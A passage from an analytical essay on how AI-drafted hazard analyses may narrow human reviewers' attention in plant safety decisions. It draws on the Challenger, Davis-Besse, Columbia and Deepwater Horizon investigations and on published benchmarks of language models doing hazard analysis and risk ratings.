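A group has a second defence against a bad draft, which is that several people read it. At the valve meeting, five people besides the maintenance manager and the system engineer could find what is missing. Suppose the draft omits the valve of the same make that broke without warning, and each of the five has a 30 percent chance of noticing the gap. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

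0.7⁵ = 0.17

Now suppose they read the assistant's draft before thinking about the valve themselves, and that this cuts each person's chance to 10 percent. The chance that all five miss the hazard becomes

0.9⁵ = 0.59

These percentages are again illustrative. Under them, the group misses the hazard three and a half times as often, and it would need 17 such reviewers to return to its original miss rate. A modest loss per person becomes a large one for the group because the plant relied on five separate chances to catch the error.

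The multiplication is valid only if the reviewers' misses are independent, but people who have read the same draft are likely to overlook the same things. If the draft completely distracts all five reviewers in half of such meetings and leaves each a 20 percent chance of noticing the hazard in the other half, each reviewer's average chance is still 10 percent, but the group misses the hazard 66 percent of the time. The calculation also treats the hazard as caught once one person notices it, although that person still has to speak up and persuade the rest.

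However, the assistant might have found the broken valve itself. With the numbers above, AI-first reading leaves the group no worse off if the assistant includes the hazard at least 72 percent of the time. A draft written entirely by the system engineer could also narrow what colleagues look for, so the fair comparison is with reviewers who have read no draft.

The closest measurement comes from software. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's reviews. The model's reviews redirected the experts' attention. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. This supports the idea that a draft affects where people look. It doesn't show a drop like the one from 30 to 10 percent, since the experts apparently found about as many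 serious problems as they did without the model's help.

### The competence shadow

In March 2026 Siddique published a model that applies this kind of reasoning to hazard analysis. It describes a "competence shadow", a narrowing of the engineers' own thinking that occurs when they work from an AI-generated analysis. Four mechanisms produce it, and Siddique assigns each a number for the share of the reviewer's normal ability that remains:

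| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks mainly about the kinds of failure that the draft covers | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | Spends most of the effort checking listed hazards instead of looking for missing ones | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Drops some findings because they disagree with the assistant | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Gets less time, because the draft was ready so quickly | 0.6 |

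Multiplied together, these leave about 0.10, or a tenth of the reviewer's ability to find hazards that the assistant missed. Siddique assumes that an unaided engineer finds 85 percent of the hazards (q_h = 0.85) and the assistant 65 percent (q_AI = 0.65). When one engineer checks the assistant's draft, the share found is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × 0.10 × q_h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The first term is the share of hazards the assistant finds, and the second is the share the engineer adds from the remaining 35 percent. Together they find 68 percent of the hazards, 17 percentage points less than the engineer would have found alone. With no shadow, the same formula gives 95 percent.

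Siddique calls this arrangement serial dependency. It is an AI-first review, and the model compares it with three other ways of using the same assistant:

| Way of working | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The assistant drafts and people check | 68% |
| Independent analysis | People and the assistant work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do all the safety reasoning; the assistant formats and cross-references | 84% |
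| Human-initiated exploration | People analyse first, then the assistant looks for gaps | 90% |

The last of these is a human-first review. Siddique concludes that a company should worry more about the order in which people and the assistant work than about which assistant it buys.

### How well the model holds up

Siddique offers the four numbers as plausible values and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the 68 percent is also an illustration. Two of the mechanisms may overlap, because having less time overall and spending more of it on checking both reduce the hours left for searching. In the formula, a reviewer with 30 percent of the usual effort finds 30 percent as much, but the first hour of a search often yields more than the fifth.

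The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values, however, and would hold even if the assistant reduced the engineer's ability much less than Siddique assumes. With the assistant at 65 percent, the engineer would have to keep at least 67 percent of normal ability, instead of the assumed 10, for the AI-first review to match unaided work.

How good the assistant has to be is a different matter, and here the paper contains an error. It states that an AI-first review breaks even once the assistant finds 74 percent of the hazards. Solving Siddique's own formula gives

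q_AI = 0.85 × (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.84

At 74 percent, the pair would find only 76 percent of the hazards. A company that relied on the printed figure could adopt an AI-first review believing that it had lost nothing, while missing nine more hazards in every hundred than its engineer would have missed alone. The correct figure is almost the same as the engineer's own 85 percent, because a reviewer who adds so little can't make up for a much weaker assistant. It also follows that if the assistant is better than the engineer, the AI-first review is the better choice, however strong the shadow.

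An overall detection rate doesn't show which hazards an assistant misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which models reviewed short programs, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that required knowledge of the program's field, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, all five reviews raised some issue other than the planted bug and declared the faulty program correct. If hazard analysis is similar, an assistant that scores 84 percent overall could list every familiar valve failure but miss one specific to the plant.

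Siddique also assumes that reviewers keep every correct finding from the assistant, and leaves its wrong findings out of the formula. In the model, false hazards therefore waste no time, and nobody accepts a false statement such as "the leak is small and steady". Both simplifications favour the AI-first review. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* suggests that wrong output matters a great deal. It describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67 percent better when the AI's predictions were most accurate, but much worse when the predictions were bad.

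The 88 percent figure for independent analysis is misleading because it is for three people and an assistant, while the 85 percent baseline is for one person. For one person with an assistant, the same formula gives 84 percent, slightly worse than with no assistant. Adding the assistant's list to an engineer's own should not reduce the number of hazards found. The drop comes from a fixed deduction of 12 points for blind spots that people and the assistant share, which Siddique does not apply to the unaided engineer. With the same deduction, three unaided people also find 88 percent, and the assistant adds less than 0.2 points.

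With the same number of people, independent analysis still beats an AI-first review, by 84 to 68 percent with one person and by 88 to 73 percent with three. If a plant is going to use an assistant, the model supports keeping the analyses separate, but it doesn't show that the assistant improves on what the same people could do without it.

The 90 percent figure for the human-first review uses one person as a fairer baseline, but it leaves out time compression, which Siddique says also affects the first, manual phase. Siddique suggests a milder time factor of 0.85 for independent analysis. If managers cut the engineer's time in a human-first review to the same degree, the result falls to 81 percent, below the unaided baseline. The benefit of a human-first review may therefore depend on whether the plant still allows enough time for the manual phase, which trials could test.

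### What experiments would have to measure

Some of the missing numbers should be fairly easy to obtain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a way to estimate the probability at which clinicians act, and researchers could adapt it to shutdown decisions. To get other numbers, groups of engineers would have to review realistic cases with known hazards, with and without an assistant.

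| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Evidential weight of the assistant's reassurance | Compare how often it argues convincingly for running in matched safe and unsafe cases |
| Weight that readers give it | Ask for their estimates of the risk before and after they read the draft |
| Stopping threshold | Vary the risk, the cost of a shutdown and the possible loss, and record when the group stops |
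| Each reviewer's chance of spotting an omitted hazard | Compare people who read the draft first with people who analyse the case first |
| Overlap between reviewers' misses | Compare how often everyone misses a hazard with what the individual rates predict |
| Share of hazards the assistant finds | Count separately by severity and by how specific the hazard is to the plant |
| Handling of the assistant's findings | Count correct findings that reviewers reject and wrong ones they accept |
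| Time for the review | Record the hours that managers allow with and without an assistant |
| Effect of one person's discovery | Count how often a hazard that one reviewer noticed changes the group's decision |

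## What accident investigations show about persuasive explanations

Nobody appears to have run those experiments on groups of engineers yet, but accident investigators have reconstructed real decisions that resemble the one about the valve. In the four cases below, people had a warning but accepted a technical explanation for disregarding it. The cases date from 1986 to 2010, so none involved an AI assistant.

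### Challenger, 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past some of them. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, therefore recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

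The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reconstructed the next two hours from testimony. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold didn't seem to explain the leaks. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, argued that a second O-ring was in position to seal the joint if the first sealed slowly. He was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected to adding a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

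Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, as black as coal. When NASA asked him for numbers, he had none. Thiokol's people then left the call for a private discussion, which took thirty minutes instead of the five they expected. Boisjoly showed his photographs again and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint, but both gave up when the managers seemed not to be listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then reversed the advice. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that his colleagues had found the temperature data "inconclusive, and therefore they recommended a launch". INPO's later rule would have treated inconclusive data as a reason to stop.

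Lund explained the reversal in his testimony: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready before, and he recognised the change only days later. Nobody could have met the new standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that a proof that all six joints would fail would have been wrong about the five that held. The sixth leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

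One reassuring number that night was correct but irrelevant. McDonald asked how NASA could launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the boosters were qualified for. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was a comfortable 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much propellant would cool only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. The propellant's temperature was almost no guide to the condition of the seals. An AI tool that confuses a safety limit with an operational range makes the same kind of mistake.

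The objection about the warm flight also had an answer, in data that NASA and Thiokol already possessed. The charts that evening concentrated on flights with damaged seals. The commission's analysts later compared all 24 flights and found damage on every one of the four coldest, at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is

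7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. Boisjoly's impression was sound, but he couldn't defend it in the form his listeners demanded.

### Pressure or habit

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at NASA's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. The commission also blamed poor communication. When NASA asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke, and the officials who gave final approval for the launch never learned of the argument.

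Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, that offers a rival explanation. Vaughan argues that the managers were applying their usual standards, not knowingly gambling with lives or breaking rules. For years, engineers and managers had examined each damaged O-ring, found a technical reason why the damage was tolerable, and then treated that amount of damage as normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. On the evening before the launch, the usual standards favoured numbers over an engineer's impression of some photographs.

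Much of the commission's own evidence fits this. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After unusually bad damage in 1985, it imposed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. Reports to senior managers described later damage as another instance of the same problem and no cause for concern, and the booster project stopped logging it as an anomaly.

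The two readings suggest different remedies. If pressure from a customer caused the reversal, engineers need a stronger right to refuse. If Vaughan is right, conscientious people who followed the same procedures would probably have launched too, because the mistake was already part of what they considered normal. A draft based on a plant's past evaluations could repeat such a mistake. If engineers had accepted a leak of 1 litre a minute in one evaluation and 2 in a later one, an assistant could cite both as precedents for accepting 3.

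### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

In 2001, several American nuclear plants found cracks in their nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack that ran all the way round could let the pressure inside eject the nozzle, and the reactor would lose cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the most susceptible plants to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to run until its planned refuelling at the end of March. Six plants of similar design had inspected their nozzles, and all had found cracks. In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down because they could not assure public safety without an inspection.

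The NRC never issued the order. Its inspector general, Hubert Bell, reports in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that assistants to the NRC's commissioners asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but unsafe a few days later. The staff had chosen the date for practical reasons and had no good answer. They didn't really need one, because the draft order was based on the missing inspection, not on anything that would happen at New Year. The same objection works against almost any deadline, including one for the leaking valve, because a single extra day rarely adds much risk.

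FirstEnergy then offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take other precautions. On 28 November, an NRC manager asked a dozen or so staff members whether to accept the offer or issue the order. Three voted for the order. The manager then called a second vote, on whether they thought a nozzle ejection or other serious event would happen before 16 February. Everyone agreed it was unlikely, and the three dissenters decided not to file a formal objection. Staff could favour a shutdown in the first vote because too little was known, but they could object in the second only by predicting an accident.

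Bell concluded that the NRC had informally adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem". The regulations required only a lack of reasonable assurance. FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking, and a single confirmed leak would have obliged the plant to shut down within 30 hours. But confirming a leak required an inspection, which itself required a shutdown. Bell also found that the delay was due in large part to a wish to spare the company money. FirstEnergy's president told him that the plant would have shut down without an order if the NRC had called to say it was necessary.

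NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected nearly all of this on behalf of the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He pointed out that the agency had always allowed later inspections if a plant could justify them, that the experts had agreed unanimously on the safety question, and that their estimate was right. The February inspection found 24 cracks in five of the 69 nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was little more than an inch long.

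The inspection also led to the discovery of damage nobody had been looking for. When one nozzle tipped sideways during repairs, workers found a cavity the size of a football beside it. Acid in the leaking reactor water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. There was no accident, but the NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, calls the incident the most serious safety issue in the country's nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

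The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) explains why acid deposits that had been visible on the reactor's lid for years seemed harmless. Engineers in the industry and at the NRC expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which barely corrode steel. But tests that imitated a leaking nozzle had shown that acid in solution could remove about 4 inches of steel a year, enough to get through the lid in 20 months. Some people at the NRC knew of these tests, but most did not. The industry had also assured the agency in 1993 that routine inspections would catch any corrosion in time, and the agency accepted this without verifying several of the assumptions behind it.

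The staff who voted in November had therefore analysed one hazard correctly and overlooked a worse one. Meserve said that holding the cavity against them was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". That is a fair defence of their estimate for the nozzles, but a weaker one of the decision to put off the inspection, since one reason for demanding proof of safety is that some hazards are missing from the analysis. The delay probably did little damage. At the fastest rate in the tests, six weeks would have added about half an inch to the cavity, so most of it must have existed when the staff voted.

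### Columbia, 2003

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. NRC's *Safety Culture in the ROP*, a training text for inspectors, notes that foam had come off on earlier flights and caused minor damage. Some engineers suspected that this strike was worse, but managers limited the investigation because they regarded foam as a known issue. This was another case of normalization of deviance at NASA, 17 years after Challenger.

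Engineers wanted photographs of the space shuttle Columbia's wing while it was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers would not pursue the images unless the engineers first showed that the flight was in danger, but the engineers needed the images to show that. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers who led the damage assessment, wrote an email protesting the decision but never sent it.

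A program called Crater, which estimated how deeply debris would dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, predicted that this piece of foam would make a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But Crater's test data came from pieces of about 3 cubic inches, and this one was an estimated 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. A crowded slide shown to managers had a headline about the "conservatism" of the test data and gave the difference in size on its last line.

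Crater is a limited counterexample to the worry that tools make people less cautious. The debris was 640 times the tested size, so Crater's alarming prediction had no better foundation than a reassuring one would have had. The fatal hole was also in the front edge of the wing, which is made of a different material. The engineers had good reason to distrust the prediction, but they mistakenly treated that as evidence that the wing was sound, when the wing's condition was still unknown.

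### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, the crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether a newly cemented well would keep oil and gas out. They ran a negative-pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the seal is good, the pressure stays at zero. The pressure on the drill pipe kept rising again after the crew released it, and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch.

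The Chief Counsel of the presidential commission on the oil spill investigated how the crew explained the pressure in the drill pipe. According to surviving witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced drilling supervisor, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy drilling fluid above a closed rubber seal pressed down through the seal on the fluid below. He said he had seen it before. Donald Vidrine, one of two BP supervisors, was doubtful and asked for another test on a second pipe, the kill line. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, and the group declared the test a success, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi.

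Because both pipes opened into the same space, they should have shown the same pressure. A bladder effect would have raised the reading on both, so it couldn't explain the difference. Drilling experts consulted by the Chief Counsel's team dismissed the theory altogether. Gas reached the rig less than two hours after the test, and the explosions killed 11 people. Anderson was among them, so his account of the conversation is missing.

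Nobody on the rig seems to have argued about the burden of proof. Neither BP nor the rig's owner had a standard procedure that defined a passing result, so the crew could keep testing until one result looked acceptable. The well was also about six weeks behind schedule.

### The common pattern

In all four cases, people explained a warning without checking the possible problem behind it. Each explanation included some correct engineering facts: Challenger's joints did have a second O-ring, dry acid crystals are nearly harmless, most foam strikes had done little damage, and drilling fluid is heavy. The explanations came from a major customer, an industry body, senior managers and an experienced rig worker, all of whom had standing with their listeners. The doubters mostly had an observation they could not explain, which is hard to defend against a colleague who can offer a mechanism.

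Schedule pressure was a less consistent factor in these accidents. It was clear at Challenger and Deepwater Horizon, and at Davis-Besse FirstEnergy wanted to keep its refuelling date. But engineers there had believed for years, with no deadline to meet, that dry boric acid crystals would not corrode the reactor head. Columbia was already in orbit, so only the schedule of later flights was at stake.

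The burden of proof also shifted in different ways, through a customer's questions at Thiokol, a reworded vote at the NRC, and a condition for taking photographs at NASA. No one in these cases proposed abandoning the rule that safety comes first. To notice the shift, a group would have to listen for particular questions, such as "Can you quantify that?" or "Do you expect an accident before February?"

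### What the cases cannot show

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. They also study failures. If engineers gave a confident explanation for an anomaly in 1,000 meetings and were right in 990, accident reports would describe only some of the other ten, and a reader might conclude that confident explanations are usually wrong. Nobody appears to have counted how often a confident explanation was right and prevented a needless shutdown.

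Accident investigations rarely record unheeded warnings that end harmlessly, but the Challenger investigation did. On the morning of the launch, ice covered parts of the pad. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because it didn't know where the ice would go when the engines lit. NASA's managers did not take this as a request to stop. The commission wrote that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe", but found that the ice did not contribute to the accident. The burden of proof had shifted twice within a day, once over the O-rings and once over the ice, and only the first shift was followed by disaster. The public knows about the ice only because an O-ring failed. The four cases show that a plausible explanation can lead people to dismiss a justified warning, but not how often this happens.

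### What an assistant could add

None of the investigators studied an AI assistant, so applying this pattern to one is inference. An assistant could easily supply the explanation, such as the worn valve seat at the valve meeting. It has no standing itself, but its explanation may gain some when an engineer signs the draft or when the text cites industry documents. Schedule pressure would still come from the plant, but an assistant could make it more effective because a manager who wants a justification by the end of the meeting can now get one.

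An AI assistant could equally have helped the doubters. A search tool might have found the corrosion tests that most of the NRC's staff didn't know about, and an assistant could have done the calculation Boisjoly needed in a few seconds. An assistant today would probably also reject the bladder effect, but only because the disaster made that explanation notorious. It would not have that advantage with a bad explanation that nobody has exposed yet.

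An AI assistant's effect would have depended largely on what people asked it. Thiokol's managers ended their discussion by writing down reasons to launch. If they had asked an assistant for such reasons, it could have used the second O-ring and the warm flight with soot to write a persuasive page. If Boisjoly had given it the temperatures of all 24 flights and asked whether cold mattered, it could have given him the number NASA wanted.

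## Tests of AI tools on hazard analysis

How well an assistant analyses hazards also affects whether it helps the doubters in a meeting or the people trying to reassure them. Researchers have tested language models on hazard analysis since 2023, usually by giving a model a system description and comparing its output with experts' work.

A hazard list can be valid without being complete. Suppose a leaking valve has 20 hazards worth recording, and the assistant lists 34, of which 10 are real. The list is 29 percent valid (10 of 34) and 50 percent complete (10 of 20). The 24 wrong entries take up the group's time and can lead to commission errors, while the 10 missing hazards can lead to omission errors. Experts can judge validity one entry at a time, but measuring completeness requires a full list of the real hazards. Nobody has such a list for a working plant, so researchers use an expert's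 list, which may also have gaps.

### Early tests

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that about 64 percent of the answers contained useful information, though an answer could presumably meet that standard with one good cause among several bad ones. Siddique also cites Charalampidou and colleagues, who found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. An example of an unsafe control action is an operator closing a valve too late. Siddique also reports that a study by Collier and colleagues found models adequate at thinking up hazards but weaker at numerical risk estimates.

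In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on a car's automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention because its output was unreliable. The models in these studies are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

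*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers published between 2023 and 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Studies that relied mainly on prompting repeatedly found that the models missed rare hazards, produced generic or duplicate entries, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak safety measures. Of the 90 papers, 26 discuss ideas without fully implementing them. Many of the others use public examples, which a model may have seen in training along with a published analysis. Such tests could overstate how well a tool would perform on unpublished records, such as a valve's history.

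### Worksheets that resemble an expert's

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each had to produce a complete HAZOP worksheet, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity to the experts' text. But only 19 to 37 percent of the accident scenarios were valid. (Siddique quotes these figures but attributes them to Qi and colleagues.)

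A worksheet can therefore closely resemble expert work and still be mostly wrong. If a model changed "reverse flow" to "low flow" in the HAZOP row for the valve and kept the rest, the row would share nearly all its words with the correct one. But the stated cause, a worn seat that lets reactor water back into the pipe, would no longer explain the deviation. A reviewer who skims for the right vocabulary would probably accept the row.

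The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as instructions and checks. For the valve, a procedural safeguard would be a leak reading every shift, and an engineered one would be a second relief valve. Procedures are cheap and let the plant keep running, but they depend on people following them correctly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how many valid scenarios the strongest models of late 2026 would produce.

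*From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) found a different weakness in a test on nuclear plant safety. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse how operators might fail after a tube bursts in a steam generator, the component where reactor water heats the water that drives the turbine. Analysts use such studies to get figures like the earlier "operators fail to isolate the line one time in 10". The model first invented two accident scenarios from its training data, then analysed them with a method the NRC developed.

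The scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic procedures and alarms, although some of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. Two experts in the method found serious problems with the analysis. The model skipped required steps, including the timeline and the breakdown of the operators' tasks. It split actions that analysts normally treat as one, and it used terms from other methods. It also named the dominant ways the operators could fail before calculating any probabilities.

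An engineer who knew the plant but not the method could easily have missed these errors. Hildebrandt and Arigi tested one model and gave it no plant documents, so an assistant that retrieves the NRC's manual might do better.

### Risk ratings by newer models

The largest recent test comes from the car industry. Engineers grade each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers encounter the situation, and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table in the international standard ISO 26262 converts the three grades into an overall rating. The lowest rating, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough. Ratings from A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

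*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had rated in industrial workshops. All involve a car whose motor delivers power when it shouldn't. The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, showing them three solved examples each time. The models usually identified the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events behind the accident was 0.20 out of 1. Another language model scored these descriptions, and its scores correlated well with those of certified engineers on a sample.

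GPT-5.5 scored best on the overall rating. The table compares it with simple if-then rules, one of which assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give rare grades the same weight as common ones.

| What the model had to grade | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5, written reasoning first | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of injuries | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
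| Frequency of the situation | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Ease of avoiding harm | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Overall rating | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

When GPT-5.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, it did worse on all four grades, and worse than the simple rules on three of them. The version with a page of reasoning would probably be more persuasive at the valve meeting.

Two engineers who reviewed each case independently agreed about 90 percent of the time, so the task isn't hopelessly subjective, although people agree more readily when they check an existing rating than when they rate from scratch. Wu and colleagues cover only one type of malfunction, and GPT-5.5 is a generation behind the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may do much better, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them.

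### Which way the ratings lean

False alarms threaten caution less than underrated hazards do, so Wu and colleagues counted how often the models gave a QM rating to a case that the engineers had rated A, B or C. This error favors proceeding, because a QM rating removes the special safety requirements. Across the nine models, it happened in 14.9 percent of such cases when the models answered directly and in 41.0 percent when they wrote out their reasoning first. For the most dangerous cases, rated C, the figure rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent.

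The researchers give no matching figure for ratings that were too high, but their other results suggest that these were common. With direct answers, the nine models got the overall rating wrong about 70 percent of the time on average, and wrongly cleared hazards account for at most 15 of those 70 points. In some of the remaining errors, the models must have confused one higher rating with another, but many were probably harmless cases that they rated as dangerous. In one example, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers rated the case B because the driver has a realistic chance to avoid a collision. The model rated it D, which is higher than any rating in the collection.

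The same models seem to have raised many false alarms under one prompt and judged many real hazards safe under another. If that holds for other tools, a plant can't rely on a single test of whether an assistant tends to overstate or understate hazards, because an engineer may change that tendency by adding "explain your reasoning" to the request.

Direct comparisons suggest that AI models rate risks lower than people do, at least in cybersecurity, which would favour proceeding. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 professionals and five models to rate the risk in 18 descriptions of a company's security practices. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models, which included ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave an average rating of 1.94, while the professionals gave 3.60. The two sets of ratings had a correlation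 of about 0.8, so the models mostly recognised which practices were riskier.

A correct ranking doesn't help much if a group has to decide whether a risk is above a fixed threshold. If the group acted on every rating of 3 or more, it would act in 17 of the 18 cases using the professionals' average ratings, but in only three using the models'.

Pinto and colleagues say that the models underestimated the risks, but the study has no correct answers to check either group against. The professionals also disagreed widely with one another, and some were interns or worked mainly in software. Most of the descriptions were reassuring, such as the statement that the company makes regular backups and can restore critical data within eight hours. The models may have accepted such statements, while people with experience of real companies doubted them. A system engineer's draft evaluation is also full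 of reassuring statements, and a tool that accepts them all would review it poorly.

### Readings within limits

Suppose a valve is leaking at half the licence limit, and the relief valve and pressure alarm have also deteriorated, but each still passes its own test. A cautious reviewer would worry about the combination. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested whether models flag such combinations in indoor air and other workplace measurements.

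In 20 of the 60 scenarios, several sensors gave high readings but none exceeded its limit. One had carbon monoxide at 56 parts per million with a limit of 70, and carbon dioxide, fine dust and chemical vapours each at about 80 percent of their limits as well. Occupational safety rules in the United States include a formula for such mixtures, which adds up the fractions:

56/70 + 1,640/2,000 + 44/55 + 810/1,000 = 3.23

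A total above 1 is cause for concern. The models typically listed each reading as within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe. When a single sensor's reading exceeded its limit, they almost always identified it.

Iqbal concludes that all five models rarely or never gave a warning in the combined cases, but their scores for recommended actions vary more. DeepSeek still suggested 59 percent of the appropriate actions, compared with 76 percent when one reading was over its limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 77 to 17 percent, and ChatGPT-4o from 28 percent to zero. The test is small and uses invented readings. The formula is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and no occupational hygienist checked the expected answers. The models were older or smaller, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

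Even so, the models mostly checked what was allowable, and INPO's rule also asks what is prudent.

### Missing details and undue credit

A general description of a hazard can also make it look less serious. In another example from Wu and colleagues, the engineers described a car that accelerates unexpectedly on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's description had the car accelerating on a "straight urban road" and hitting the vehicle in front. The accident is right, but the description leaves out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver can stop in time. For the valve, a similar omission would be a row that correctly lists "leak through worn seat" but doesn't mention that the leak has doubled.

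Two of the errors in the nuclear test also made the operators look more reliable than the method allows. Claude treated favourable conditions as making errors less likely, although the method recognises only conditions that have no effect or make errors more likely. It also counted warning signs that appear before the reactor shuts down, whereas risk analysts typically count only the signs named in the emergency procedure. Claude never calculated a probability, so the size of the effect is unknown. An engineer who copied these assumptions into the valve's risk estimate might replace "one time in 10" with a lower figure.

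### Does a preference for inaction favour stopping?

Some evidence suggests that language models have a cautious streak. Cheung and colleagues reported in the journal PNAS in 2025 that models favour inaction in moral dilemmas more than people do. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. (It is unrelated to an omission error, which is a missed problem.)

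An assistant with this bias may advise against a risky new action, such as launching a shuttle or installing a temporary drain line. But the plant with the leaking valve is already running, so a preference for inaction would favor keeping it running over shutting it down. The assistant's answer might also depend on whether the engineer asks "Should we shut down?" or "Should we approve eight more weeks of operation?", because each question presents a different choice as the action. INPO's rule avoids this problem by requiring proof of safety for continued operation as well as for new work.

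Moral dilemmas are also very different from engineering evaluations. A dilemma usually includes the consequences of each choice, but the valve group is meeting because it doesn't know the consequences of its own choices.

### Long lists of weak warnings

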